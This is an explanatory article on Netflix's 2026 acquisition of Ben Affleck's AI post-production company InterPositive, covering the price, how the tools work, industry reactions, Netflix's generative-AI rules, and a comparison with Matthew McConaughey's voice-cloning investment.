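# Hollywood's reaction to Netflix buying Ben Affleck's AI company InterPositive

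## What did Netflix buy from Ben Affleck?

InterPositive is a Los Angeles company that makes artificial intelligence (AI) tools for finishing films and television series. The actor and director Ben Affleck founded it in 2022, and the streaming company Netflix announced on 5 March 2026 that it had bought it. InterPositive's software works on footage that has already been shot. Filmmakers can use it to change the light in a scene, erase the wires that hold up a stunt performer, or create a shot from an angle that nobody filmed. Netflix paid about $587 million in cash for the company, which had some sixteen employees and almost no public profile.

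Hollywood was already nervous about AI when the news broke. Fear of the technology had helped cause the strikes that shut down much of the industry in 2023, and by early 2026 video generators such as Seedance 2.0, from the Chinese company ByteDance, could turn a typed sentence into lifelike footage. Affleck presented InterPositive as a different kind of AI, which filmmakers would build from their own material and control themselves. Some in Hollywood and the press believed him. Others saw a threat to writers, actors and post-production crews. Much of the disagreement is about what the software does and what its makers trained it on.

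### The deal and its timing

*Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers*, Netflix's announcement of 5 March, is mostly a statement by Affleck. InterPositive's entire team would move to Netflix, and Affleck would become a senior adviser. Netflix did not give a price or explain what Affleck would do as an adviser, or for how long. Bloomberg Law's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Founded AI Moviemaking Business* (2026) put the team at about a dozen people, while Gray (2026), in *Ben Affleck's big payday*, put it at 16 engineers, researchers and creative staff.

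InterPositive had stayed out of public view for four years. A person who regularly works with AI start-ups told TheWrap that they had never heard of it, and neither had the many others in the field they asked. Two more people knew that Affleck was working on something but not what it was. The company's LinkedIn page went up on the day of the announcement. A search for the name that morning would have turned up a visual effects firm in Budapest instead.

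The few employees whom TheWrap could identify came from both film and AI. Joe Penna, the chief creative technologist, is a film director who had worked at Stability AI, the company known for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Wes Palmer, the creative technology manager, had arrived the previous July from Eyeline, Netflix's in-house visual effects and research division. Netflix is now folding InterPositive into Eyeline. Because of the secrecy, nearly everything public about how the product works comes from the buyer and the seller.

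The purchase was Netflix's second deal with Affleck that week. A few days earlier it had signed an agreement with Artists Equity, the production company that Affleck runs with the actor Matt Damon. Michigan Public's *Netflix acquires Ben Affleck's AI company* (2026) describes it as a multi-year first-look deal, which gives Netflix the first chance to develop and distribute the pair's streaming projects. Netflix had also released *The Rip*, a thriller starring both men, in January. Moltenbrey's *A trusted companion or a wolf in sheep's clothing?* mentions a rumour that Damon and the investor Gerry Cardinale, a co-founder of Artists Equity, helped to found InterPositive. If it is true, Netflix dealt with much the same people both times.

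Netflix had also just lost a much larger deal. In December 2025 it had agreed to buy the studios and streaming business of Warner Bros. Discovery for $83 billion, according to Michigan Public. On 26 February 2026 the Warner board declared a rival bid from Paramount superior, and Netflix withdrew. Paramount then paid Netflix a $2.8 billion termination fee, nearly five times what InterPositive cost. The loss and the fee probably didn't prompt the InterPositive purchase. The talks were almost certainly under way while Netflix still expected to own Warner Bros., because the seven days after it withdrew left very little time to value, negotiate and close the purchase of a company.

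### From "undisclosed" to $587 million

The price was secret on the day of the announcement. Six days later, Bloomberg Law's *Netflix to Pay as Much as $600 Million* (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said that Netflix had paid less than $600 million in cash. They also said that InterPositive's owners would earn more if the business met certain performance targets, which nobody has published.

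The $587 million price became news on 17 July, when Manfredi (2026), in *Netflix Paid $587 Million in Cash for Ben Affleck's AI Startup InterPositive*, reported it from that day's regulatory filing. Netflix had already disclosed it in its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for January to March, the quarterly report that companies listed in the United States file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The sentence that Gray quotes from the July report appears there word for word. In a short note on acquisitions, Netflix states that it completed one in March for "approximately $587 million, consisting of cash consideration". It does not name the company, which is probably why few people noticed. The company can safely be identified as InterPositive, because Netflix listed it as a first-quarter purchase in its April letter to shareholders and the note gives no other completed deal.

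The cash-flow statement in the same filing lists $585.7 million for acquisitions in the quarter, so Netflix had paid nearly all of the $587 million by the end of March. Netflix does not explain the small gap, which may be cash that InterPositive held, since a buyer normally subtracts that. The $587 million therefore cannot include payments that depend on future performance. If Bloomberg's sources were right about the $600 million ceiling, those payments come to about $13 million at most. However, American accounting rules treat a payment that sellers receive only if they stay on as employees as wages, not as part of the purchase price, so larger rewards for the staff could exist outside this figure. Netflix also does not divide the price between the software, the footage and the people.

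The price is high for a small firm, at close to $37 million for each of 16 employees, and equals about 60 per cent of what Netflix spent on technology and development in the quarter. If Netflix spends $20 billion on content in 2026, as TheWrap projects, a saving of 3 per cent in that year would cover the price. But more than half of the content cost in Netflix's first-quarter accounts was for licensed titles, where the tools would have less to work on, so the saving on the films and series that Netflix produces would have to be about twice as large or take two years to arrive. Even so, the price could make sense without a revolution in filmmaking. Bela Bajaria, Netflix's chief content officer, played down cost-cutting as a motive in the company's video about the deal. Moltenbrey quotes her as saying that "it's really about better" and not always about cheaper.

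### Work that begins when the shoot ends

InterPositive's tools are for post-production, the editing, colour, sound and visual effects work done after a film is shot. This work starts with the dailies, the unedited footage from each day of the shoot. Crews film most moments several times and from several positions, so the dailies are many times longer than the finished film.

Visual effects, or VFX, are images that artists make or alter after filming and combine with the camera footage. VFX artists create dragons and spaceships, but much of their work is repair. Suppose a stunt performer hangs from a wire in front of a brick wall. An artist has to remove the wire, fill in the bricks behind it, and rebuild the performer's sleeve where the wire crosses it. Artists often do this by tracing shapes frame by frame, which is called rotoscoping. Film runs at 24 frames a second, so a five-second shot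 has 120 frames.

Other repairs change the apparent lighting or framing of a shot after the crew has filmed it. Relighting is useful when, for instance, clouds came over halfway through filming a conversation, so one actor is in sunshine and the other isn't. Editors can already do a crude version of reframing by enlarging part of the picture, but this makes the image less sharp.

Text-to-video models, such as Seedance 2.0, are a different sort of tool. These AI systems produce a video clip from a written description, without a shoot. Affleck said that the early AI video he saw would "often fall apart", and Netflix was careful to distinguish its purchase from these models. Elizabeth Stone, its chief product and technology officer, told TheWrap that InterPositive's tools fit into real production work and do not run on text-to-video prompts.

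### How InterPositive builds its tools

InterPositive is named after the interpositive, a positive print that a film lab makes from the edited camera negative as an intermediate step toward the copies shown in cinemas. The company's software is likewise used between the shoot and the finished film.

Affleck and a small team began by filming a private collection of footage on a soundstage, an indoor studio where the crew controls the light and sound. They ran the shoot much like a full production. According to The News International's *Ben Affleck drops his bold vision for AI's role in filmmaking* (2026), filming and training the models took eight months. In the announcement, Affleck says he wanted the system to use the vocabulary of directors and cinematographers. He does not describe the footage further, but a soundstage is useful because a crew can film an action, move one lamp and film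 it again. The two clips then differ in almost nothing except the light, so anyone labelling them can write down exactly what changed. Footage from finished films rarely includes such pairs.

The team used this material to train what Affleck calls its first model. He describes the model's subject as visual logic and editorial consistency. These are the habits that let an audience accept separate shots as one continuous event. For example, the light keeps coming from the same window, and two people in conversation appear to face each other even though the crew filmed them an hour apart. Affleck says the model had to handle missing shots, replaced backgrounds and wrong lighting. He says the team deliberately kept its datasets and models small and focused them on filmmaking technique "rather than performances".

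Filmmakers then feed in their dailies, and further training on that footage adapts the general model to their film. TheWrap calls the result a "mini-model", but the term used here is "production model". The procedure resembles fine-tuning, in which an already trained model goes through a shorter round of training on a narrow set of examples. Affleck keeps insisting that the film comes first because a production model can't be trained until a crew has shot some footage.

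In the video that came with the announcement, Affleck said that filmmakers could then use their model to remove stunt wires, reframe a shot, shape the lighting, enhance a background or get a shot they had missed, Michigan Public reports. These tasks differ greatly in how much new imagery the software has to generate. Removing a wire changes a few pixels in a recorded picture, while every pixel of a missed shot is new. Netflix uses the term "GenAI tools", short for generative AI, for what InterPositive brings. Like text-to-video software, these tools generate images, but existing footage constrains their results more tightly.

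### A scene with a missing angle

In an invented example, two sisters argue across a kitchen table. The director films the whole argument in a wide shot, then films close-ups of the elder sister, but runs out of time to film any of the younger one. Three weeks later, the editor realises that the most important part of the scene is the younger sister's face as she hears that the house is already sold. The only footage of it is the wide shot, where her face is small and in profile.

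The usual fixes are poor. Enlarging the wide shot makes the face bigger but blurry, and it stays in profile because cropping doesn't change the camera angle. The editor can stay on the elder sister, but then the audience doesn't see the reaction. Or the producers can pay for a reshoot, which means getting back both actors, a crew and the kitchen.

With InterPositive, the production would already have supplied its dailies, which include close-ups of the younger sister from other scenes, the kitchen from several sides, and hours of footage shot through the cinematographer's chosen lenses. The production's model has trained on all of it. The editor marks the moment in the wide shot and asks for a new camera position in the terms a crew would use on set, perhaps a close-up over the elder sister's shoulder. The software generates a few versions, taking the timing of the actress's movements from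 the wide shot and leaving the original sound recording unchanged.

The editor then compares each version with the real close-ups. The sisters should seem to look at each other, the window light should fall on the correct cheek, and the mug should still be in her left hand. Some versions will probably fail. If one passes, a visual effects artist cleans up its edges, a colourist matches it to the shots on either side, and the editor takes it to the director for approval. If it is rejected, they cut around the gap, as editors always have. Affleck and Netflix have described the process only in outline, so the middle steps of this example are guesswork, but they have promised that the AI will train on the film's own dailies and that a person will decide whether to use the result.

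The example also doesn't quite fit the phrase "rather than performances", because a close-up of someone listening is a performance. The dailies don't show the far side of the actress's face in that second, and training on her other scenes cannot recover it. The model generates a likely version based on how she looked and moved elsewhere. Affleck replies in the video that the tool cannot impose foreign reactions on a character, because it has trained only on the character that the actor already built. That would narrow the range of what the tool produces, unlike typing a description into Seedance. But the actress still did not do precisely what the audience would see her do. This problem mostly disappears for a missed shot of a hand on a doorknob or an empty hallway.

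### What the company has left unsaid

Affleck says that the team "built in restraints to protect creative intent" but does not say what they are. They might be technical blocks, such as a refusal to generate a face, or only the way the menus are designed. It is also unclear what happens to a production model when the film is done. In the video, Affleck says that filmmakers control the models they build. Bloomberg Law describes a tool that "learns as it goes", which could mean that it improves during one film or that it carries something from each film to the next. A director who hands over several hundred hours of dailies would want to know which. Who will get access to the tools is unclear too. Affleck looks forward to opening them to "the broader creative community", while Netflix wrote to shareholders about providing them to "our creators".

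Stone told TheWrap in March that the product was not yet a finished tool ready for every production, and that Netflix still had work to do on the technology. By the autumn, Affleck had used AI on his own Netflix film *Animals*, according to The A.V. Club's *Ben Affleck praises his "ethical" AI use in new film Animals* (2026).

The largest gap concerns the training data, on which much of the company's reputation depends. In March, TheWrap reported, InterPositive said it had trained its model without public assets or "copy-protected" material (presumably copyrighted work). Affleck explained why at a Bloomberg conference on 30 September. He said most existing models had learned from the work of people he knew, which made him uncomfortable. The News International reported that he also did not think it was "a viable business".

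Developers commonly train a video model in stages. In a long early stage, the model learns how cloth moves and how shadows fall from an enormous and varied collection of clips. In a shorter late stage, developers use a small, carefully chosen collection to steer the model towards a particular job. Footage from one soundstage suits the late stage very well, but there is probably too little of it for the early one. Even if Affleck's crew had recorded ten usable hours every working day for eight months, which no crew does, it would have had fewer than 2,000 hours, and general-purpose video models learn from vastly more than that.

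One possible explanation is that InterPositive built a small model from scratch. TheWrap pointed out that the model has a much narrower job than a general video generator, and Affleck's remark about deliberately smaller datasets and models fits this reading. Alternatively, the team may have used the soundstage footage to adapt a model that another developer had already trained. InterPositive's statement could then be true of its own training but leave open whether the other developer had used licensed footage or films taken from the internet without permission. Netflix's announcement does not settle which explanation is right, because it does not mention a base model or give the hours of footage, the model's design or any test results. Affleck's reported remarks in the autumn did not provide these details either.

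## Why did some in Hollywood and the press welcome the deal?

People who welcomed the deal mostly did so because a filmmaker had designed the software. Affleck and Netflix encouraged this view. Moltenbrey quotes Affleck as fearing that AI would "grow outside of the ecosystem of filmmakers and artists". In the announcement, Elizabeth Stone said that innovation should "empower storytellers, not replace them", and Bela Bajaria promised filmmakers more choices and control. All three had a stake in the deal, but some people outside Netflix agreed with them.

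TheWrap wrote in a 9 March analysis that Netflix and Affleck had seemingly found a way to embrace AI "without freaking everyone out". It called the purchase a smart play because Affleck's credibility would help Netflix present itself as a safe place to try the technology. Bryn Mooser, chief executive of the AI studio Asteria, told TheWrap that it was "a good move" and that filmmakers trust Affleck. Mooser knows the field, but he also stands to gain, because Hollywood's acceptance of InterPositive would make Asteria easier to sell. Asteria's main product is also a model that clients adapt by training it on their own material, as Pulliam-Moore (2026) pointed out in *Bespoke AI models are the next big thing in filmmaking*.

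Kimberly Owczarski, who studies media franchises at Texas Christian University, had less at stake. Michigan Public quotes her as saying that Affleck's standing as a star, filmmaker and producer "gives substantial weight" to his promotion of responsible AI. The most favorable trade article was No Film School's *Ben Affleck's $600M Bet on AI*. It called Affleck's approach a "third path" between thinking AI will end cinema and wanting to replace everyone with prompts. The article also predicted some job losses.

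Directors, cinematographers and editors who endorsed the purchase by name are much harder to find. Hardly any of them could have seen the software, so the lack of endorsements doesn't mean they opposed the deal. Some film people were certainly open to a compromise on AI. Hundreds, including Affleck, had joined the Creators Coalition on AI, a group formed in late 2025 that calls its position "not a full rejection of AI".

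### The fight over Seedance 2.0

The timing also helped. ByteDance had released Seedance 2.0 in the second week of February 2026, and clips of Marvel and Star Wars characters soon spread on social media. Other users typed a few words to generate video of a fist fight between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt.

Hollywood responded to Seedance 2.0 within days. Axios' *Disney sends cease and desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports that Charles Rivkin, head of the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major studios, told ByteDance on 12 February to stop infringing. Disney's lawyers wrote to the company the next day. According to TheWrap's *Disney Hits ByteDance With Cease-and-Desist*, the lawyers accused ByteDance of supplying Seedance with a "pirated library" of Disney's characters. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that includes the actors' union SAG-AFTRA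 and the Directors Guild of America, called it "wholesale theft".

By 16 February, ByteDance had promised to restrict the tool (The Decoder, 2026), but the MPA still sent its own cease-and-desist letter on 20 February, alleging "pervasive and widespread infringement". It was the MPA's first such letter to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). Netflix and other studios had already taken action by then.

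Netflix announced the InterPositive purchase thirteen days later. InterPositive seemed less threatening than Seedance because its software needed a real shoot and, the company said, had not been trained on copyrighted work. The Ankler's *Why Did Ben Affleck Start an AI Company in Secret?* argued that Hollywood objects most loudly to models that create new video, and increasingly accepts AI tools that adjust lighting or clean up effects.

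InterPositive falls partly on both sides of that line, because a tool that supplies a missed shot also creates new video. The contrast with Seedance also combines two complaints, that a developer used other people's work without permission and that its software does work people used to do. The studios' letters to ByteDance were about permission. The Decoder mentions that Disney had even signed an exclusive deal with OpenAI, although OpenAI makes the text-to-video model Sora. InterPositive could therefore worry a visual effects artist even if it had permission to use all its training data. And because the company hasn't fully explained where its model came from, even the argument about permission depends partly on trust.

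### A filmmaker behind the software

There is decent evidence that Affleck did more than lend his name to InterPositive. In December 2025, the United States Patent Office granted the company a patent that lists him as the inventor under his full name, Benjamin Geza Affleck-Boldt. According to The Next Web's *Netflix buys Ben Affleck's AI filmmaking startup* (2026), he started the conversation with Netflix in the autumn of 2025. In the video about the deal, he said he had worried about technology companies that wanted to "get the human out of it".

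An earlier Netflix project shows why a filmmaker's involvement could matter. Netflix engineers had built a machine-learning tool for match cuts, edits that join two shots with similar shapes or movements, such as the cut from a bone thrown into the air to a spacecraft in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey*. *Automated for the People* (2024), an essay in the journal Flow, asked whether any film editor would want such a tool. Filmmakers usually plan their most meaningful match cuts long before the edit, then storyboard and shoot them accordingly, so editors rarely need software to find matches afterwards.

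InterPositive's tasks are much closer to the problems editors have. Wires get into shots, clouds move, and crews run out of time. The supporters were probably right about this, and a director was more likely than an engineer to choose those tasks. The tasks were well chosen in 2022, but that doesn't show who will control the tools now. Affleck was the founder and chief executive when his team designed the software, and he is now an adviser at Netflix.

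### "Your own material"

Affleck's second argument is about ownership. "You are building a model from your own material," he says in the video. The attraction for a director is that a production model should give her images that look like her film, while a general video generator gives her images based on a mass of other people's work.

However, when Netflix commissions and pays for a film, the footage normally belongs to Netflix, not the director. Netflix's rules for production partners list unreleased assets, scripts and production images as examples of "Netflix-owned materials". A production model trained on those dailies would presumably belong to Netflix too, unless the director's contract gives her rights in it. Affleck's "you" is therefore more accurate for a producer who owns the film, as he often has, than for a director Netflix has hired.

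The sale also limits where filmmakers can use the tools. The Next Web reports that Netflix will offer them to its creative partners and has no plans to sell them commercially. A cinematographer who gets used to the software on a Netflix series will have to work without it on her next job for Paramount. This makes commercial sense for Netflix, which gains something its competitors lack. But artists who can use a tool only while working for one company don't control it the way they control a camera.

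### Techniques and performances

The patent gives some support to Affleck's claim that the models focus on techniques "rather than performances". For *What does the patent behind Netflix's acquisition of Ben Affleck's AI company actually do?*, Follows (2026) read all 68 pages of the patent, which covers a "captioner", a model that describes how footage was filmed. It can identify details such as the focal length of the lens, the movement of the camera, and how much of the picture is in focus. If a shot showed a person crossing a street, an ordinary vision system would describe that action, while the captioner would also note that the camera is low and moving forward.

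Follows, a film-industry analyst, concluded that the patent supports the company's claim that it wants to enhance filmmaking, not destroy it. He doubted that any but the most ardent opponents of AI would object to a model that provides useful information about real footage. He is probably right, but a captioner only describes pictures, and people argue about AI that can relight a scene or produce a missing shot. Text-to-video models also learn from clips paired with written descriptions, so a good captioner would be just as useful to a company building a model like Seedance. The patent confirms that Affleck's team taught a model the vocabulary of a film crew, but it doesn't establish what the generating part of the system will do with an actor's face.

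The training footage included actors. FutureParty quotes the trade publication Deadline, which described a "storehouse of visual data created by human actors" on a soundstage. This doesn't contradict Affleck, since a model would struggle to learn how window light falls on a face without footage of faces, and the actors presumably knew what they were being paid for. But the distinction between "techniques" and "performances" describes the aim of the training better than its contents. The distinction is even weaker when a production adds its dailies, because those consist largely of performances.

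### Who has the last word?

The promise that artists would still make the decisions did more than any other to win people over. Affleck separates the human parts of filmmaking from the "logistical, difficult, technical stuff that often gets in the way". The Substack writer Govaere agrees with him that AI can imitate taste without having it, but gives examples that make the two parts seem harder to separate. A cinematographer may leave a scene dark so that viewers don't understand the image too quickly, and an editor may stay on a face for longer than logic requires. Someone correcting the "wrong" lighting would have to know that the darkness was deliberate.

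Suppose the director and the studio disagree about it. Netflix's rules on generative AI, which TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* quotes at length, give some idea of who would win. They contain five principles for production partners:

- The output must not copy identifiable features of other people's copyrighted work.
- The tools must not store, reuse or train on the production's material.
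- Partners should work in a secure system where possible.
- Generated material must be temporary and stay out of the finished film.
- Nobody may use AI to replace or generate performances, or work that a union contract covers, without consent.

A partner that can meet all five principles may only have to tell its Netflix contact. One that can't, or isn't sure, must ask for guidance and may need written approval. The software developer Willison (2025) quoted the same wording in November 2025, and *Netflix sets AI guardrails for content production partners*, published on the marketing blog ContentGrip in June 2026, described much the same principles. So Netflix doesn't seem to have rewritten them after it bought InterPositive.

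InterPositive's normal use conflicts with two of these principles, because the software trains on the production's dailies and its images are meant for the finished film. Netflix isn't necessarily breaking its own rules, since it wrote them for partners and can approve any use it likes. The ban on training is probably there to keep unreleased footage out of other companies' models, which is less of a worry when Netflix owns the software. Cartoon Brew lists AI-generated material in final deliverables among the uses that always need Netflix's written approval, so a director who wants to use InterPositive on a finished shot would need Netflix to agree. The published principles don't require Netflix to get the director's agreement, so she would have to rely on her own contract or her union's for that protection.

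Mark Lezama, a copyright litigator at the law firm Knobbe Martens, said that the rules can reduce Netflix's legal and reputational risk, but that their success depends on whether partners comply.

The rules are better for actors. Netflix requires explicit, documented consent before anyone makes a digital replica of a performer. It also tells partners to be careful about changing the emotional tone or intent of a performance, and warns that even subtle edits may cause legal trouble. In the earlier invented kitchen scene, where the software generates the younger sister's reaction, the production would have good reason to ask the actress first, so the rules protect her more than the phrase "rather than performances" does.

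Directors could lose a way of protecting their work that the rules don't mention. Most of them lack "final cut", the contractual right to decide which version of a film is released, so some have limited the footage available to edit. John Ford was known for shooting so little spare footage that a studio had few ways to recut his scenes. If the director of the kitchen scene skipped the younger sister's close-up so that the audience would watch the elder sister, a producer who disagreed would once have needed a reshoot. With a production model, the producer could have the close-up made after the director had left. A human would still make the decision, but it would be the producer rather than the director, as Affleck's supporters had in mind.

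How often this happens will depend on how much Netflix interferes, and Affleck and Damon have given different impressions of that. In January 2026 Damon said on Joe Rogan's podcast that Netflix had urged them to restate a film's plot "three or four times" for distracted viewers. Affleck disputed this on 30 September and said Netflix had given him no notes on *Animals* (Cheng, 2026, *Ben Affleck Walks Back Matt Damon's 'Claim' Netflix Demanded Plot Repetition*). He may well be right about his own film, but he is an Oscar winner who advises Netflix and had just sold it a company, so a first-time director shouldn't expect the same treatment.

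### Doubts about whether it worked

Even sympathetic writers weren't sure that the software could do what Affleck described. TheWrap, in an otherwise favourable analysis, warned that AI start-ups often promise too much. InterPositive was little known among AI specialists, but this is weak evidence against it because the company had deliberately kept a low profile. Stone's admission that the tool wasn't ready for every production is stronger evidence, because she had a strong reason to make it sound finished.

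Pulliam-Moore raised a more technical doubt. The pitch depends on the core model having been trained on enough kinds of production to handle whatever a filmmaker shoots. But no single standard of good lighting suits both a horror film and a sitcom, and he suggested that this might be why the model needs a production's dailies to be useful. If so, the tool would probably work best on long series with plenty of footage in a consistent style. It would struggle with a scene that looks unlike the rest of the film. He also complained that AI companies talk about "empowering" creative workers but rarely explain what that involves.

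*Animals* could have helped answer some of these questions. Affleck said on 30 September, nine days before the film's release, that he had used AI "for lots of things" in it, and called it a good example of ethical use because it is "a very human movie". The A.V. Club assumed he meant InterPositive's software. If he did, the tools had become good enough for at least one demanding director, although he also built them. Affleck was reluctant to say what he had used AI for, and compared himself to a magician who would spoil the show by explaining the tricks. That is a fair reason to keep quiet before a premiere, but effects studios often publish before-and-after breakdowns once a film is out. A breakdown of a single relit scene would let other filmmakers judge the results for themselves.

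## How does Affleck's company compare with Matthew McConaughey's investment in voice cloning?

Affleck's standing among filmmakers helped Netflix present the deal, but critics could easily complain that he had repeatedly discussed AI in interviews without mentioning that he owned an AI company. On 11 March 2026, six days after the announcement, the columnist Erik Barmack wrote in The Ankler that stars were warning about AI in public while quietly investing in it. According to the caption on the column's illustration, Affleck and the actors Natasha Lyonne and Joseph Gordon-Levitt had all aligned themselves with campaigns for human creativity and had also launched AI companies.

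The Ankler repeated the charge on Instagram. *Backlash against Ben Affleck for sale of his AI company to Netflix* (Winston, 2026) describes growing anger online, but the only criticism it quotes is that post, so it's hard to tell how many people were angry or whether they worked in film.

Matthew McConaughey faced a similar complaint a few weeks earlier, when he was advising other actors to prepare for AI while holding a stake in ElevenLabs, a company that clones voices. He and Affleck are both Oscar winners who publicly backed AI and invested in it, but they did quite different things.

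### What Affleck said while the company was secret

Berger (2024), in *Ben Affleck says AI can't 'replace human beings making films'*, reports that Affleck called AI a "craftsman at best" at Delivering Alpha, CNBC's investor conference, in November 2024. He said it could write good imitation Elizabethan verse but not Shakespeare, and that films would be among the last things it replaced. People who feared AI liked this part of the talk very much, but Affleck also expected AI to take over the laborious and expensive parts of filmmaking. "I wouldn't like to be in the visual effects business", he said, because AI was going to "hammer that space", and maybe it shouldn't take 1,000 people to render something.

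Affleck made a similar argument on Joe Rogan's podcast in January 2026, and Siegler quotes it at length in *My Boy's Wicked Smart on AI*. Affleck called chatbots' writing "really shitty" because it "goes to the mean, to the average". He did not expect AI to make films "from whole cloth", and was rude about Tilly Norwood, a synthetic performer (an AI-made screen character that isn't a copy of a real person). He thought AI would become a tool like visual effects. Actors could wear parkas in a studio, and the software would add the North Pole setting. It would also do the work of "500 guys in Singapore making $2 an hour" to render a superhero film.

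All of this is consistent with what Affleck was building, and his 2024 talk as a whole gave a fair outline of InterPositive's business. InterPositive doesn't write scripts or turn a typed sentence into a film, and Affleck lists background replacement among the problems its model handles. He had mostly objected to AI writing, although Winston's article describes him more broadly as having spoken out against AI.

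Slane (2026), in *Netflix acquires Ben Affleck's AI startup InterPositive*, notes that Affleck had never publicly mentioned the company before the day Netflix announced the deal. He told a room of investors that AI would badly hurt the effects industry, but not that he was making software to do some of its work. By the time he met Rogan, InterPositive had its patent and Affleck had already approached Netflix. He told Rogan that much of the talk about AI changing everything came from people trying to justify their companies' valuations. Less than two months later, Netflix announced that it had bought InterPositive. Siegler, who wrote before the company was publicly known, was delighted that an actor could discuss data-centre spending and the version numbers of OpenAI's models.

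Start-ups often work in secret, and Affleck may have had good commercial reasons to do so. But he could have disclosed that he had a financial stake in AI without revealing InterPositive's name or methods. TechRadar's *'I can't stand what it writes'* presented his Rogan remarks as a film-maker's views, and its only concern was that he was "downplaying the influence" AI could have. Readers would probably have weighed the remarks differently if they had known he sold AI tools.

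Affleck's explanation is that he changed his mind. Winston reports that in the video about the deal he described being worried about AI at first and later seeing it as a "really meaningful innovation". In the autumn, according to The News International, he said he "kind of had a heart attack", rang Matt Damon and told him they had to make as many films as they could in the next few years "because we're finished". This may well be true, but it doesn't explain the silence. He founded the company in 2022, so he had probably got over the worst of his alarm long before he spoke to CNBC or Rogan.

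Affleck's statements about jobs are harder to reconcile. Fore (2026) reports in *Ben Affleck says predictions that AI will wipe out jobs* that he dismissed such predictions as "propaganda" in the autumn. He said that films that use AI have the same number of people and that "in fact, more people technically are being employed". Two years earlier, he had thought that effects workers were in trouble. Perhaps he has since seen productions use the tools and decided that he was too gloomy. However, Fore quotes no figures from him, and he now advises a company that wants crews to accept the software. Fore also cites Labor Department data showing that the American film and video industry lost 49,000 jobs, or 21 per cent, between 2016 and 2026. Both the remark and the data could be right, since one film can hire more people while the industry shrinks.

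### Who signed the letters?

The charge of hypocrisy would be stronger if Affleck had signed a letter against the kind of technology he was making. He is known to have joined only one campaign, the Creators Coalition on AI, and its members could own a company like InterPositive without breaking any promise.

Other campaigns were angrier. *Copyright Protection Guardrails Against OpenAI and Google*, an open letter from March 2025, accused the two companies of seeking a special exemption from copyright law. Lyonne and Gordon-Levitt both signed it. Neither Affleck nor McConaughey is among its printed signatories, although anyone could add a signature through the petition site. In January 2026 Gordon-Levitt also backed a campaign called "Stealing Isn't Innovation". Its 800 supporters included Scarlett Johansson and Cate Blanchett, according to TheWrap's *Scarlett Johansson, Cate Blanchett Among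 800 Creatives Condemning Big Tech*, but Affleck was not one of its headline names.

The 2025 letter asks AI companies to negotiate licences with the people whose work they use, but it doesn't really oppose AI either. Lyonne signed it as a member of Asteria, alongside Bryn Mooser. Eleven people also signed from Moonvalley, the AI company that developed a video model with Asteria. Both companies said their own training data was properly licensed, so these signatories were asking competitors to follow the same rule, which was also in their own commercial interest.

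Gordon-Levitt made a similar defence when the Creators Coalition launched. PetaPixel's *Creators Coalition Will Face Down the Threat From Generative AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the threat comes "not from generative AI as a technology" but from the unethical practices of many big AI companies. Barmack largely accepts this distinction. He argues that Hollywood gave up on stopping AI some time ago and is now fighting over control of it, including who owns the data and who gets paid when a digital version of a star is used. If that is right, an actor can sign the letters and own an AI company without contradicting himself. The defence is weaker for Affleck, because his critics also complained that he had kept quiet.

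Some famous people have been quite open about their AI interests. Fore mentions that the director James Cameron joined the board of Stability AI in 2024. Ashton Kutcher's venture firm raised $243 million in 2023 to back AI start-ups, including OpenAI, and the next year he talked happily about using Sora to generate his own films. Many people in Hollywood would have disagreed with him, but his investments were public.

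### A newsletter in Spanish

McConaughey is one of the investors who have been open about their investments. In November 2025, he and ElevenLabs announced his investment in the company, which he had worked with since it started in 2022. Levy (2025) reports in *McConaughey, Michael Caine Team With ElevenLabs for AI-Versions of Their Voices* that the sum was undisclosed. McConaughey would also use the company's software to make a Spanish audio edition of his newsletter, *Lyrics of Livin'*, in his own voice.

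Voice cloning usually happens in two steps. A speech model first trains on recordings of many people to learn how written words sound, where speakers pause and how the pitch rises in a question. It is then adapted to one person's voice using a sample of his speech, which captures traits such as his accent and rhythm. Some systems convert a short sample into a list of numbers that guides the general model. Others train the model further on hours of the person's recordings, which tends to give a closer likeness. Someone can then type a sentence, and the model generates the sound. McConaughey doesn't have to record any Spanish, because the model has learned the language from other speakers and can combine it with his voice.

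InterPositive's system is also a general model that is trained further to adapt it to one film, and it raises a similar question about consent. McConaughey can agree to the use of his own recordings, but not on behalf of everyone whose speech was used to train the general model.

The same announcement included Michael Caine, then 92, on different terms. He joined the Iconic Voice Marketplace, where companies can ask to use a famous voice for projects such as audiobooks and advertisements. ElevenLabs passes each request to the person or rights holder, who negotiates a licence with the company. Quartz's *Alright, alright, alright* stresses that a project goes ahead only if the actor or his representatives approve it. Quartz also reported that McConaughey's voice was in the marketplace, but this seems to be a mistake. Levy says it was not, and McConaughey isn't on the full list of 28 names he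 printed.

Most of the people on that list, including John Wayne, Judy Garland, Amelia Earhart and J. Robert Oppenheimer, are dead, so they can't refuse a script as Caine can, and whoever holds the rights gives permission instead. Mark Twain is also on the list, although no recording of his voice is known to survive, so his "clone" must be largely invented. No Film School's *Why McConaughey and Caine's AI Move Just Changed Hollywood* supports the principle that a company has to ask and pay, but raises concerns about families who might "just want money" and about clones saying things the people themselves would have hated.

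### "Own yourself"

At a Variety event in February 2026, McConaughey told the actor Timothée Chalamet that AI had already arrived and that there was "too much money to be made" for a moral plea to stop it, according to the Daily Dot's *It's here*. He said actors should protect themselves by trademarking their "voice, likeness, etc."

The Decoder's *Matthew McConaughey says AI is alright, alright, alright* reports that the US Patent and Trademark Office approved eight of McConaughey's trademark applications, including one for a seven-second clip of him standing on a porch. His company, J.K. Livin Brands, holds the registrations, which Sterba and Hintz's *Celebrity Trademarks and AI Deepfakes* describes as a mix of sound and motion marks. His catchphrase from the 1993 film *Dazed and Confused* was registered on 16 December 2025, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Alright, Alright, Alright*.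 McConaughey told the Wall Street Journal that when anyone used his voice or likeness, he wanted to know it was "because I approved and signed off on it".

The trademarks may not help much. A trademark tells buyers who is behind a product, and its owner can sue over a copy that would confuse them. McConaughey could use one against a fake advertisement in which his clone says "alright, alright, alright", but he would have a much weaker case against a clone reading a new sentence, since he registered particular clips and not the sound of his voice in general. His lawyers hoped that the threat of a federal lawsuit would also discourage fakes that weren't selling anything, though one of them admitted, "I don't know what a court will say in the end." Meeker, in *Actors Trademarking Themselves*, thought it more accurate to say that the lawyers were generating fees, or perhaps humouring a demanding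 client.

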